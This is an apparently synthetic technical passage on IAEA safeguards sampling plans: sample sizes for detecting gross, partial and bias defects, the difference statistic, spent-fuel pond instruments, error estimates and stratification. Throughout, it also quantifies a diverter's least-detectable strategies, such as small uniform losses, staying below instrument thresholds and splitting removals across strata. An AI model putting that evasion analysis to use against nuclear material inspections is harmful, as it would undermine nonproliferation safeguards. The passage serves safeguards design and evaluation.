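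A small amount of scatter reduces the chance of detection much less. If the contents of the powder containers followed a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 5% of the mean, the fullest containers would hold about 10% more than the average. The diverter would typically need 20 of them instead of 22. The standard sample of 46 would then have about a 94% chance of detecting the diversion. Using the IAEA formula, inspectors would need to check 51 containers to bring that back to 95%.

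This scatter is normal in a working plant because the process doesn't fill every container to exactly the same level. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, treat the content of each item as a random variable and assume that the operator takes everything from as few items as possible. The number of items the operator has to falsify is then also random, as is the sample size needed to reach a given chance of selecting one. They therefore judge a plan by its expected sample size, which measures inspection effort, and its expected selection probability, which measures effectiveness.

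An inspector who has the operator's itemised list does not have to rely on the average. The inspector can sort the list from the fullest item to the emptiest and add up the declared contents until they reach M. The number of items counted is the fewest that could supply the goal quantity. Using that number as d in the IAEA formula protects against a diverter who empties any set of items that together hold at least M. In the example with two sizes of container, this method gives the 62 checks, 14 more than sorting the containers into strata. It is also 16 more than the standard sample of 46, whereas the IAEA formula and the exact calculation differ by at most three.

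## Catching items from which only part has been taken

The sample sizes so far protect against a diverter who empties containers completely. A diverter can instead take a little from each of many containers, so that each still holds close enough to its labeled amount to pass a quick check. Inspectors therefore measure some of the items with a more accurate instrument, and much of the planning goes into finding how few of these costlier measurements they need.

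### More false records, each harder to recognise

The falsified fraction, γ, is the share of an item's declared content that the diverter removes. Each falsified item then yields γx of material instead of x, so the number of defects becomes

d = M/(γx)

rounded up. In the stratum of 360 powder containers averaging 0.375 kg of plutonium, a diverter who wants 8 kg has to empty 22 containers, take a fifth from 107, or take a tenth from 214. The fraction can't go below about 6%, because at that point the diverter is already taking from every container.

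Falsifying more containers makes it likelier that the sample will include one. In exchange, the inspector is less likely to recognise it. Suppose that an instrument's readings scatter around the true content in a bell curve whose standard deviation is a fraction δ of the declared content. Under the IAEA procedure that Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, describe, an item counts as a defect if its reading falls more than three standard deviations below the declared value. The true content of a falsified item already lies γ/δ standard deviations below that value, so the identification probability is approximately

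q = Φ(γ/δ − 3)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed value falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean. If δ is 10%, the inspector recognises a loss of 50% almost every time, a loss of 30% half the time, and a loss of 10% about once in 44 measurements. The wide margin keeps false alarms rare, at about one in 740 measurements of untouched items.

The inspector selects a given falsified item with a chance of n/N and then recognises it with a chance of q, so it escapes with probability 1 − nq/N. If the measurement errors are independent, the chance that all d falsified items escape is about

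β = (1 − nq/N)^d

With q = 1, this is the IAEA formula from before, and like that formula it slightly overstates the chance of a miss. For the powder stratum, the manual's sample of 48 containers and an instrument with a 10% error, it gives these results:

| Share taken from each container (γ) | Containers falsified (d) | Chance of recognising a selected one (q) | Chance of missing the diversion (β) |
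|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 100% | 4% |
| 50% | 43 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 72 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 107 | 16% | 10% |
| 10% | 214 | 2.3% | 52% |
| 6% | 356 | 0.8% | 68% |

Taking half from each container is a bad choice for the diverter, because it nearly doubles the number of false records and the instrument still detects almost all of them. As the fraction taken drops below about 30%, q falls much faster than d rises, and the diverter's chance of escaping detection increases quickly. A plan that would detect the loss of 8 kg 96% of the time if containers were emptied would miss it more than half the time if the diverter took a tenth from each of 214 containers.

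The true chance of a miss may be higher, because the formula for q assumes that readings of a depleted container scatter as widely as readings of a full one. Bevill and colleagues use a version in which the error is proportional to what the container actually holds. Readings of a depleted container then scatter less, so when the loss is smaller than 3δ, fewer of them fall below the alarm line. In the powder stratum, this raises the chance of a miss from 10% to 22% at γ = 0.2, and from 52% to 69% at γ = 0.1.

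### Six precise measurements

Checking more containers with the same instrument is a poor way to detect small losses from each one. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of a tenth from each container, the inspector would need to measure about 220 of the 360. If the diverter took 6% from each, even measuring all 360 would give just under a 95% chance of detection.

An instrument with an error of 1% detects practically every container that is missing a tenth of its material, so the inspector only has to select one such container. If 214 of the 360 containers are defective, the IAEA formula gives 360 × (1 − 0.05^(1/214)) = 5.004, which rounds up to six measurements. The exact calculation gives only four, because more than half the containers are defective.

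A precise instrument also detects empty containers, so the inspector can include these six in the sample of 48 and check the other 42 with the crude instrument. The chance of missing emptied containers stays at 4%. The chance of missing partial losses now peaks at about 3%, when the diverter takes around 15% from each container, and at γ = 0.1 it falls from 52% to about 2%. Adding 170 crude checks instead of using six laboratory-quality measurements would barely have closed this gap.

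### The rule in the 1982 manual

The IAEA manual reaches its second sample by a simpler route. It treats the crude instrument as having a sharp threshold: the instrument recognises every loss above the threshold and none below it. A diverter who knows this will take just under the threshold from each item, because that requires the fewest false records that the crude check can't expose. The manual therefore sets γ at the threshold, calculates d = M/(γx) and applies the usual formula to find how many items need an accurate measurement:

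n = N(1 − β^(γx/M))

It calls this a variables test in the attributes mode, because the inspector uses each measurement only to make a yes-or-no decision about that item. The inspector can later use the same measurements in a different test, which pools the differences over many items to find losses too small to show in any one of them.

The manual's suggested threshold is four times the measurement error, or 20% for an instrument with a 5% error. For tipping a drum, which has no assignable error, the suggested threshold is 50%. In the feed stratum of 12,000 containers averaging 20 kg of uranium, a 20% threshold means the diverter can take 4 kg from a container without the crude check detecting it, and needs 375 containers to collect 1,500 kg. For a 95% chance of detection, the formula gives 95.48, so the inspector measures 96 containers accurately and also plans 470 crude checks.

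The second sample is about one-fifth the size of the first because γ is 0.2 and, by the rule of thumb from the last section, the number of accurate measurements is roughly γ times the number of crude ones. Improving the crude instrument therefore reduces the number of expensive, accurate measurements needed. If the inspector could only tip the containers, with a threshold of 50%, that number would rise from 96 to 238.

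The manual's other example shows that the formula can give a sample size for a diversion that is impossible. For the powder stratum, the manual sets γ at 0.04 and obtains 2.02, which rounds up to three measurements. But taking 4% from all 360 containers would yield only 5.4 kg of plutonium, less than the diversion the sample is meant to detect. The three measurements are still worthwhile because the inspector needs accurate data for other purposes, and the manual recommends a minimum of about three per stratum.

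A threshold of four times the error is deliberately cautious. By the formula for q, an instrument recognises a loss of that size 84% of the time, but the manual assumes it never detects a smaller one. Setting the threshold too high only makes the second sample larger than necessary. The manual also reports that limited calculations gave basically the same plans when the diverter could take any fraction of an item.

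### Giving the cruder instrument some credit

In some cases the cautious rule greatly increases the number of precise measurements required. For the powder stratum and an instrument with a 10% error, it sets the threshold at 40% and requires 20 precise measurements. The calculation above required only six because it included the crude instrument's chances of detecting smaller losses.

Before the manual was published, Sanborn (1981) showed in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* that inspectors could make fewer variables measurements by using a better, but still conservative, approximation for the detection probability. His method kept the manual's protection against a diverter who splits the loss between strata. He later extended the approach to any number of instruments in *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification*. He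 explains there that advances in measuring nuclear material without opening its container had given inspectors several methods, each with its own accuracy and cost. His scheme combines these methods into one plan with a guaranteed probability of detecting the loss of the goal quantity.

The formula for β assumes that the crude instrument's errors are independent, so each falsified container in the sample gives the inspector another chance to detect the loss. If the instrument is miscalibrated, however, it will read too high for every container measured that day. In the extreme case, where all 48 measurements share a single error, the inspector effectively has only one chance. The probability of detecting a diverter who takes a fifth from each container then falls from about 90% to 16%, and measuring more containers would not raise it.

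The algorithm of Lu and colleagues starts from this worse case. It has three steps:

1. The planner calculates an ordinary sample for emptied items.
2. The planner calculates the chance that the crude instrument would recognise a partial loss. Since the errors may be shared, the algorithm takes the chance of overlooking a single defect as an upper bound on the chance of overlooking all those in the sample. If q exceeds the intended detection probability, a larger sample can still reach the target. If it doesn't, no sample size will.
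3. The planner finds the fraction γ at which the diverter would do best against the crude instrument, and assigns enough of the sample to a more accurate one to cover it. The rest of the sample stays with the crude instrument. If the diverter could still take amounts too small for the second instrument, the planner repeats the step with a third.

Lu and colleagues also treat independent errors, which they describe as the less conservative case. In *A Comparison of Some Algorithms for Sample Size Determination in Inventory Verification* (1988), Franklin, of the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, presented a method that allows any pattern of correlation between errors and any number of instruments. It chooses the sample for each instrument after accounting for what the less precise instruments contribute. Franklin compared the cost of the resulting plans with that of plans from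 traditional algorithms and from dynamic programming, which breaks an optimisation problem into stages. He found that more sophisticated planning could save inspection effort, by an amount that depended on how the errors were correlated.

The IAEA now plans for up to three measurement methods in a stratum. For drums and cylinders, inspectors use a crude method such as tipping, or a simple radiation meter, to find gross defects. They use a more accurate measurement from outside the container to find partial defects, and weighing followed by sampling and chemical analysis to find bias defects. Bevill and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic figures, in which a store at an enrichment plant holds 600 cylinders of natural uranium, each containing 8,000 kg, and the goal quantity is 10,000 kg. Inspectors measure 40 cylinders with an error of 15%, 20 with an error of 5% and four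 with an error of 0.2%.

To evaluate such a plan, a computer calculates the chance of detection for each possible number of defects, from the smallest that could supply M to the whole stratum, and reports the lowest. A diverter who took 5,000 kg from each of two cylinders would face a 20% chance of detection. The chance is lowest, at 13%, when about 14 cylinders are each missing about 9% of their uranium. A loss of that size is well below the middle instrument's alarm threshold of 15%, so the inspector depends mainly on the four most precise measurements.

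### Three instruments at a spent-fuel pond

After fuel leaves a reactor, the operator keeps it under water, often for years, before moving it to dry casks. Inspectors can't easily reach fuel in a cask, so the IAEA requires a high chance of detecting missing fuel before the transfer. Each fuel assembly is a bundle of thin rods, called pins, that contain the fuel. In most modern designs an operator can replace individual pins, so a diverter could take anything from one pin to the entire assembly.

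Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, worked out how to divide the checks between three instruments. Two of them observe Cherenkov light, the glow that radiation from spent fuel produces in water:

- The Improved Cerenkov Viewing Device (ICVD) confirms that an object is irradiated fuel. An experienced inspector needs about three seconds per assembly. The study assumes that it reveals only gross defects, where every pin is gone.
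- The Digital Cerenkov Viewing Device (DCVD) records and analyses an image, which takes about a minute. The study assumes that it reveals partial defects in which at least 30% of the pins are missing.
- The Passive Gamma Emission Tomography system (PGET) detects gamma rays from around the assembly and can reveal a bias defect as small as one missing pin. It takes five minutes, plus two to move the assembly into place.

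These thresholds come from field trials. The study treats each as a sharp step, so q is either 0 or 1 and the diverter's best options lie just below a threshold. For an assembly of 96 pins, the inspector only has to plan for a diverter who takes 28, 95 or all 96 pins.

The first example is a pond of 2,500 assemblies from a boiling-water reactor, each containing 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium. A diverter who takes 28 pins from each assembly needs 14 assemblies to collect 8 kg, and only tomography will detect the loss. Inspectors must measure 379 assemblies by tomography to have a 90% chance of selecting at least one of those 14. If the diverter takes 95 pins from each, five assemblies are needed. Either tomography or the digital viewer will detect that loss, so the two samples together must total 922 assemblies for the same 90% chance. If the diverter takes whole assemblies, only four are needed,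 and the three samples together must total 1,094.

Krieger and colleagues define the optimal plan as the one with the fewest tomography measurements, then the fewest with the digital viewer, and finally the fewest with the simplest device. For this pond and a smaller one with 500 assemblies from a pressurised-water reactor, each containing 250 pins and 9 kg of plutonium, the optimal plans are:

| Pond | Intended chance of detection | ICVD | DCVD | PGET | Measuring time for an experienced inspector |
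|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water, 2,500 assemblies | 50% | 74 | 203 | 121 | 17 hours |
| Boiling-water, 2,500 assemblies | 90% | 172 | 543 | 379 | 53 hours |
| Pressurised-water, 500 assemblies | 50% | 0 | 170 | 80 | 12 hours |
| Pressurised-water, 500 assemblies | 90% | 0 | 231 | 219 | 29 hours |

The study calls the 53-hour plan unrealistic. Tomography takes up 44 of those hours and guards against a diverter who opens 14 assemblies under water and removes fewer than a third of the pins from each. In the smaller pond, a diverter could take more than the goal quantity from a single assembly and still leave a pin behind. The simplest device would miss this, so it doesn't help, and inspectors have to check 450 of the 500 assemblies to reach a 90% detection probability.

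The middle instrument, the digital viewer, saves a great deal of time. For a pond of 2,000 boiling-water assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium each, inspectors would need 1,072 tomography measurements for a 90% chance of detection without it, and 560 with it. The simplest device, the ICVD, can't replace it, however often inspectors use it. If they measured 20 of these assemblies by tomography and viewed the other 1,980 with the ICVD, they would have only about a 3% chance of detecting a diverter who took all but one pin from each of three assemblies.

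The workload also depends heavily on the 30% threshold. In the bulletin of the European safeguards research association (ESARDA, 2022), Branger and colleagues describe inspectors as using the digital viewer to verify that at least half of an assembly is still there. With a threshold of 50%, the formula gives about 565 tomography measurements for the large pond instead of 379, and the measuring time rises to about 72 hours. With a threshold of 10%, which Krieger and colleagues suggest for future study, about 131 measurements would be enough, and the total time would fall to about 29 hours.

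Better predictions could help lower the threshold. Inspectors compare the measured light with the amount they expect from the fuel's history. Branger and colleagues studied about 300 recently discharged assemblies for which the two disagreed, and traced the discrepancy to electrons from radioactive decay that escape the fuel and produce light directly in the water. The prediction software had left out this light, which made up 10–40% of the total. Including it reduced the typical deviation between prediction and measurement from 20.7% to 11.6%. If the light fell in proportion to the fuel removed, an alarm set at three times the deviation would be triggered by a loss of about 35%, instead of about 62%.

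Krieger and colleagues leave out the case in which a diverter replaces the stolen pins with dummies that give a similar signal. If the dummies are good enough, even tomography might have an identification probability well below 1, so the study may overstate the chance of detecting the diversion.

### Testing the plans by simulation

All these plans assume that the diverter takes the same share from every falsified item. Krieger and colleagues considered a mixed strategy in a pond of 2,000 assemblies with 2 kg of plutonium each. They supposed that the diverter removed four pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of ten others. A plan with 59, 162 and 97 measurements, designed for a 50% chance of detection, had a 91% chance of detecting this diversion, because the diverter needed 31 false records, ten of which the digital viewer could expose.

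They also report that the figure drops to 85% if inspectors draw the sample for the digital viewer before the one for tomography. This appears to be an error, because the calculation for that order leaves out the chance that tomography will detect one of the ten assemblies with 30 missing pins. Once this chance is included, both orders give 91%, as they should when inspectors assign assemblies to instruments at random.

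Krieger and colleagues leave open whether equal losses are always the inspector's worst case. The formula for β suggests that they nearly are. Each falsified item gives the diverter some material at some risk, so the diverter's best strategy is to take the fraction with the lowest risk per kilogram from each one. Mixing fractions should help only with rounding, for example when the last item need supply only a few grams. This argument assumes that errors are independent and that all items hold the same amount.

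Annadevula and colleagues, in the same ESARDA bulletin, describe a computer simulation that can test such cases without a new formula for each one. The program draws a random sample from a list of sound and falsified items, then multiplies together each selected item's chance of going undetected to get the probability of a miss for that sample. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the results. In their simplest example, an inspector measures two of ten items. Eight are sound, one has a defect that the instrument always detects, and one has a defect that it detects half the time. The exact chance of detecting a defect is 13/45, or 28.9%. The simulation gave 28.7% after 42,000 trials.

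They then simulated the spent-fuel plans. For a plan with 10, 65 and 25 measurements in the large pond, the lowest chance of detection was 13.1% in the simulation and 13.2% by formula. For the mixed strategy, the simulation gave 91.6% and the formula gave 91.3%. Both differences are within the simulation's margin of error. The agreement shows that the program does the arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't test the assumptions about the instruments, which both methods share.

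*Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* examines the statistical assumptions behind safeguards inspections. It estimates the detection probability an inspection achieved, which planners can compare with the one they intended. The simulation increases the diverted amount in steps of one-hundredth of a significant quantity for loose material, and in steps of the smallest piece someone could realistically remove, such as a pin or a plate, for fuel. After checking the simulation against the IAEA's own models, the researchers varied the assumption of equal losses and found significant complexity in how well partial-defect measurements work. They also tested how much the result depends on the assumed error of the crude instrument.

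Their last test examined the bell curve on which the formula for q is based. They used a gamma spectrometer, the HM-5, to measure the enrichment of research-reactor fuel elements while removing plates one by one. They then fitted S-shaped curves to the results and used these in the simulation instead of the formula. The formula is doubtful here because removing some plates doesn't change the enrichment of the others. The reading may therefore fall much less than the amount of uranium does, and the only way to learn how often an inspector would notice the missing plates is to remove some and measure.

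## Catching small losses spread over many items

A diverter can take so little from each item that no single reading looks wrong, even on a precise instrument. In a store holding 800 kg of plutonium, 1% of every item adds up to a significant quantity. If an inspector measures ten of these items with a random error of 1% and uses the alarm line of three standard deviations from Bevill and colleagues, each reading has a 2.3% chance of exposing the loss, and there is a 21% chance that at least one of the ten will.

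Judging each item separately wastes much of the information in those ten readings. If nothing is missing, random errors push some readings up and others down, so the average difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's should be close to zero. The standard deviation of this average is 1%/√10, or about 0.32%, so a loss of 1% from every item shifts it by more than three standard deviations. A test on the average, with the same false-alarm rate as the ten separate tests (1.3%), would detect the loss 83% of the time. This calculation assumes that no error affects all ten readings alike, which is seldom true.

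### The difference statistic

For a single stratum, the difference statistic is

D = N × (average of operator's value minus inspector's value)

If an inspector measures 12 of the 360 powder containers and finds them 20 g short on average, D is 360 × 0.02 kg = 7.2 kg of plutonium. For a whole plant, the IAEA manual's method is to add the D values for the opening inventory and receipts, and subtract those for shipments and the closing inventory. The result estimates how far incorrect figures have shifted the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF). The manual's term for this use of the measurements is variables inspection in the variables mode.

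D compares the operator's measurements with the inspector's, so it reveals the operator's error only if the inspector's measurements are unbiased. If both sample powder in the same way and make the same mistake, the mistake cancels out. The manual also cites a proof that D is the best possible test when the diverter falsifies every item in a stratum by the same amount. There was no exact solution for unequal amounts, but the manual recommends D there too because it was expected to be close to the best.

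The size of D that should cause concern depends on its standard deviation, σ. For a stratum of equal items containing a total amount T,

σ = T·√(δr²/n + δs²)

Here δr is the random relative error of an operator-minus-inspector difference, which varies from item to item, and δs is the systematic relative error, which is the same for every item in the sample, as with a miscalibrated scale. Each combines the operator's error with the inspector's by adding their squares. Burr (2016) gives a longer formula for items with different contents. In one example, where contents vary by 50% around their mean, σ is 15% larger than under a model in which error size doesn't depend on contents.

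The inspector raises an alarm if D exceeds zσ. Setting z at 1.645 gives a false alarm in 5% of honest inspections, and setting it at 3 gives one in about 740. If the diverter has taken M and hidden it in the item records, D scatters around M instead of zero, so the detection probability is

Φ(M/σ − z)

### 135 kg of plutonium

The 360 powder containers hold 135 kg of plutonium in all. To collect 8 kg by taking the same amount from each, a diverter removes 22 g, or 5.9% of the contents. The table assumes a random error of 5%, a 5% false-alarm rate and two possible systematic errors:

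| Containers measured | σ if δs is 1% | Chance of detection | σ if δs is 3% | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.07 kg | 83% | 4.90 kg | 50% |
| 12 | 2.37 kg | 96% | 4.49 kg | 55% |
| 24 | 1.93 kg | 99% | 4.28 kg | 59% |
| 48 | 1.66 kg | over 99% | 4.17 kg | 61% |
| 360 | 1.40 kg | over 99% | 4.07 kg | 63% |

If the systematic error δs is 1%, 12 measurements are enough for a 95% chance of detection. If it is 3%, measuring every container in the store gives only a 63% chance. With the stricter alarm line at three standard deviations, the inspector would need 40 measurements instead of 12 in the 1% case, and could never do better than about a 15% chance in the 3% case.

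### Errors that a larger sample can't reduce

A larger n reduces δr²/n but leaves δs² unchanged, so σ can never fall below T × δs. Write z_β for the value at which Φ(z_β) = 1 − β, which is 1.645 for a 95% chance of detection. The required sample is then

n = δr² / [(M/(T(z + z_β)))² − δs²]

If the expression in square brackets is zero or negative, no sample size will meet the target. For the powder stratum, with 95% detection and 5% false alarms, this happens once δs reaches 1.8%. The limit is inversely proportional to T, so a store with ten times as much plutonium would need a systematic error below 0.18%. The target is therefore hardest to meet at plants that handle tonnes of plutonium.

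Such a case arises in the manual's plan for the whole mixed-oxide plant to which the powder belongs. Systematic errors alone give D a standard deviation of 4.9 kg, and the goal quantity is 8 kg. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of detection stays at about 50% even with very large samples, well below the intended 95%. The manual sets the sample size "somewhat arbitrarily" at 240 measurements. It also covers a test on MUF minus D, which is sensitive to both false records and losses left in the material balance. With a 2.5% false-alarm rate, 427 measurements give a 45% chance of detection.

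Better measurements can raise the detection probability even when extra ones can't. Part of the systematic error in this plant is short-term, meaning it lasts for a limited period, such as until the next calibration. Calibrating more often can average out some of it. If inspectors could remove the short-term part completely, the maximum detection probability would rise from 50% to about 68%, according to the formula.

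In another of the manual's examples, a delivery of 22 cylinders contained about 960 kg of uranium-235. The sender and the receiver both had figures for every cylinder, so nobody had to choose which ones to sample. The receiver's total was 1.6 kg higher, and the standard deviation of the difference was 1.7 kg, so measurement error could easily account for the discrepancy. Systematic errors contributed nearly 60% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), although none exceeded 0.08%.

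### Why the manual calculates two sample sizes

A sample large enough for the difference statistic, D, may be too small to include any item with a moderate loss. In the manual's uranium plant, 39 accurate measurements across all seven strata give D a 95% chance of revealing the loss of 1,500 kg. Only eight of those measurements are in the feed stratum, which has 12,000 containers. If a diverter took just under 4 kg from each of about 375 containers to stay below the crude instrument's threshold, eight random measurements would include at least one of those containers only 22% of the time.

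The manual therefore calculates one sample size for medium falsifications, treating each measurement as a separate test, and another for small falsifications, using D. The same measurements serve both tests, so the inspector takes the larger size. For the feed stratum, the sizes are 96 and 8, so the inspector measures 96 containers. For the powder stratum, they are 3 and 12, so the inspector uses 12. Those 12 are the stratum's share of the 240 measurements, which give only about a 50% chance of detection for the plant as a whole.

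Uneven falsification also makes D less predictable. Franklin (1984), in *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic*, derives the sampling variance of D as the sum of two terms, one from the choice of items and the other from the uncertainty of the inspector's measurements. If only some items are false, D depends heavily on how many of them the sample happens to include.

To allow for this, the manual usually assumes that a diversion quadruples the random part of the variance, and it describes four as a reasonable upper limit for this factor. In a variant of the uranium example that uses MUF minus D, this assumption raises the required sample from 15 to 37.

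### Using both tests together

Burr compares the two tests on a simulated stratum of 200 items, of which the inspector measures 30. The operator and the inspector each have a random error of 10% and a systematic error of 5%. Item-by-item tests do better when the loss is concentrated in a few items, and D does better when the diverter spreads it more widely:

| Items falsified | Detection by item tests | Detection by D |
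|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 27% |
| 20 | 17% | 17% |
| 30 | 8% | 15% |
| 40 | 6% | 14% |

The article gives the two figures for ten items in the opposite order, but its next sentence and the trend in the other rows indicate a slip. Most of the percentages are low because the measurement errors are large. An inspector who applied both tests would have at least the higher of the two chances in each row, so the lowest chance in the table would rise from 6% to at least 14%.

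In *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) add the difference statistic for the stratum, calculated from the same measured items, to the usual item-by-item tests because it is better at detecting bias defects. They examine the detection probability that the two tests achieve together, and whether inspectors could measure fewer items and still meet their target.

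Suppose inspectors make 12 measurements in the powder stratum, with a random error of 5% and a systematic error of 1%, and set the alarm line at three standard deviations for both tests. Item tests alone are weakest against a diverter who takes 5.9% from every container. They have about a 33% chance of detecting this loss, even if their errors are independent, compared with 65% for D.

With both tests in use, the diverter would do better to empty 22 containers, which the tests can detect only if the sample includes one of them, a chance of about 53%. Adding D therefore raises the lowest chance of detection from 33% to 53% without requiring more measurements, and adds at most about one false alarm in 740 inspections. The inspector can then use cheap, crude checks to look for the emptied containers.

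The gain depends on good calibration. If the systematic error were 3%, D would detect the uniform loss only 11% of the time and would add little to the item tests. Inspectors also can't combine the two detection probabilities as if the tests were independent, because both use the same readings. An instrument that reads too high can cause both to miss the loss.

### Where the error estimates come from

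All these calculations need values for δr and δs. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists reference values for the random and systematic errors of each kind of measurement. IAEA analysts first estimate these errors from more than 30 years of inspectors' measurements, paired with the declared values for the same material, and outside specialists then review the estimates. Where there are too few pairs, the specialists supply provisional values from technical knowledge. The published values describe what a typical laboratory or inspection should achieve under normal conditions, so a particular instrument may do worse.

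At the 2010 review, some participants questioned the use of separate figures for random and systematic error, because the standard guide for laboratories calls for a single total uncertainty. Safeguards evaluators replied that they need both figures to calculate the uncertainty of a sum of many measurements. A platform scale, for example, has a random error of 0.05% and a systematic error of 0.05%, which combine to about 0.07%. Someone who treated the whole 0.07% as random would expect the average of 100 weighings to have an uncertainty of 0.007%, but the actual uncertainty is still about 0.05%.

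Analysts separate random from systematic error by comparing inspections. Random error scatters the differences between operator and inspector readings within one inspection, while systematic error shifts their average from one inspection to the next. Separating the operator's errors from the inspector's is harder. The usual method relies on both parties' readings rising and falling together as the items' true contents vary. Burr shows real data from three inspections, with four drums of uranium oxide powder measured at each. At two of them, the readings tended to move in opposite directions, and the method gave an impossible negative variance for the drums' true contents.

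Burr also simulated how errors in these estimates affect the sample size. In one example, the inspector needed 22 measurements for a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. Sample sizes calculated from two earlier inspections with two pairs each had a root-mean-square error of about 13 measurements. With five inspections of 100 pairs each, which Burr considers unrealistically many, the error was still about six. Burr concludes that two inspections with two pairs each are too few, and describes three to five inspections with ten pairs each as typically feasible.

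Extra pairs from the same inspections do little to improve the estimate of δs, because each inspection provides only one new example of the systematic error. Even if the random errors averaged out completely, an estimate of δs from five inspections would typically be wrong by about a third.

A wrong value also puts the alarm line in the wrong place. Suppose the inspector of the powder stratum measures 12 containers and believes δs is 1% when it is really 2%. The false-alarm rate is then 12% instead of 5%, and the chance of detection is 89% instead of 96%. If the inspector believes δs is 2% when it is really 1%, false alarms drop to about 1%, but the chance of detection falls to 86%.

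## Dividing the inventory into strata and sharing out the effort

Most of the calculations so far treat one stratum at a time, but a diverter can take material from anywhere in the plant. In the manual's uranium fuel plant, the goal quantity of 1,500 kg could come from one of the seven strata or from several. Inspectors have to decide where to draw the boundaries between strata and how many checks to make in each.

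### Drawing the boundaries

A good stratum contains items that hold similar amounts of material and that the inspector's instruments measure equally well. Bevill and colleagues advise keeping large items apart from small ones, and uniform material apart from material of uneven composition. In a mixed stratum, a diverter will look for the items that hold more material than average or are harder to measure.

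Suppose an inspector treated the fuel plant as a single stratum. The plant's 67,730 items hold 502,400 kg of uranium, an average of 7.4 kg each. For a 95% chance of detection, the IAEA formula gives 996 checks, almost the same as the total of 994 in the manual's seven separate samples. But a diverter could empty 75 of the feed containers, which hold 20 kg each, and the 996 checks would have only a 67% chance of including at least one of those 75. To raise that chance to 95% without separating the feed from the rest, the inspector would need about 2,650 checks.

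Mixing materials that differ in measurement error causes a similar problem. With the alarm threshold at three standard deviations, an inspector detects a 30% loss almost every time if the error is 5%, but only about 16% of the time if it is 15%. If both materials are in one stratum, the diverter will falsify the items with the 15% error.

Dividing a uniform stratum further adds very few checks. If the inspector split the 12,000 feed containers into two strata of 6,000, each would need 235 checks, and the total would still be 470. Very small strata require more checks overall, because the inspector rounds up the sample in each one.

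### Taking a little from each stratum

One objection to planning one stratum at a time is that a diverter could take a little from each. The 470 checks in the feed stratum have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg but only an 18% chance of detecting the loss of 100 kg, so this diverter might seem likely to escape detection.

To succeed, the diverter has to avoid detection in every stratum. The IAEA manual proves that if the inspector sizes each stratum's sample as if all of M had been removed from that stratum, the overall non-detection probability is still β, no matter how the diverter splits the removal among strata.

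Let stratum k have N_k items of average content x_k, and let M_k be the amount the diverter takes from it by emptying items. The IAEA formula sets the sample at n_k = N_k(1 − β^(x_k/M)), so the share of items that the inspector leaves unchecked is

1 − n_k/N_k = β^(x_k/M)

The diverter empties M_k/x_k items. Each escapes with roughly this probability, so the chance that all of them escape is

β_k = (β^(x_k/M))^(M_k/x_k) = β^(M_k/M)

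The item content cancels out, leaving only the stratum's share of the goal quantity. If the inspector draws the samples independently, the chances of escape multiply:

β^(M_1/M) × β^(M_2/M) × … = β^((M_1 + M_2 + …)/M) = β

The last step holds because the amounts add up to M. If β is 5% and the diverter takes half of M from each of two strata, he has a 22% chance of escaping detection in each stratum and a 5% chance of escaping it in both.

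Each kilogram diverted carries about the same risk of detection, whichever stratum it comes from. An inspector who didn't know this might plan for a 95% chance of detecting the loss of one-seventh of M from each stratum, which would take about 6,500 checks instead of 994.

The manual tests the result on three ways of collecting 1,500 kg. For each stratum, the table gives the amount taken and the chance of missing its removal:

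| Stratum | Items | Average content (kg) | Checks | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 600 kg, 0.3016 | 400 kg, 0.4497 | 760 kg, 0.2191 |
| 2 | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 600 kg, 0.3014 | 1,000 kg, 0.1355 | 220 kg, 0.6442 |
| 3 | 2,770 | 0.4332 | 3 | 120 kg, 0.7407 | none | none |
| 4 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 80 kg, 0.8459 | none | 280 kg, 0.5567 |
| 5 | 800 | 5 | 8 | none | none | 40 kg, 0.9044 |
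| 6 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | none | 100 kg, 0.8112 | none |
| 7 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 100 kg, 0.7778 | none | 200 kg, 0.6050 |
| Chance of missing everything | | | | 0.0443 | 0.0494 | 0.0430 |

All three totals are below 0.05 because the manual rounds every sample size up. The totals for the first and third strategies are slightly wrong because the manual calculates the chances for strata 5 and 7 as if each item held 4 kg, although its table gives 5 kg. With 5 kg, these totals are 0.0466 and 0.0485, which are still below the target.

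Stratum 3 contains only 1,200 kg, less than the goal quantity, but it still needs its three checks. Without them, a diverter could empty the stratum with no risk of detection and take the other 300 kg elsewhere, with only a 45% chance of being detected.

The same proof works for partial losses if the inspector sizes the sample of accurate measurements in the same way. The manual also extends the proof to a diverter who empties some items and takes part of the contents of others.

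### Where splitting does help the diverter

The proof assumes that the diverter can empty a fractional number of items and that the inspector recognises every defect in the sample. When neither is true, splitting the removal can lower the chance of detection. Bevill and colleagues show this for an enrichment plant with three strata of cylinders, where one significant quantity is 20,000 kg of depleted uranium, 10,000 kg of natural uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in the enriched cylinders.

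Each enriched cylinder contains 60 kg of uranium-235, so a diverter who wants 75 kg (one significant quantity) from this stratum has to tamper with at least two. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 cylinders, so they have about a 17% chance of selecting at least one of the two. If the diverter takes almost everything from a single cylinder, which yields nearly 80% of a significant quantity, the chance of selecting it is 8.8%.

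The diverter can take the other 20% from the depleted cylinders with only a 2.6% chance of detection, for example by removing about 0.3% from each of some 250 cylinders, a loss too small to distinguish from measurement error. The overall chance of detection is then 11.2%. If the diverter had to take everything from one stratum, the lowest chance would be 13.2%, for natural uranium, which the diverter's best split takes nothing from.

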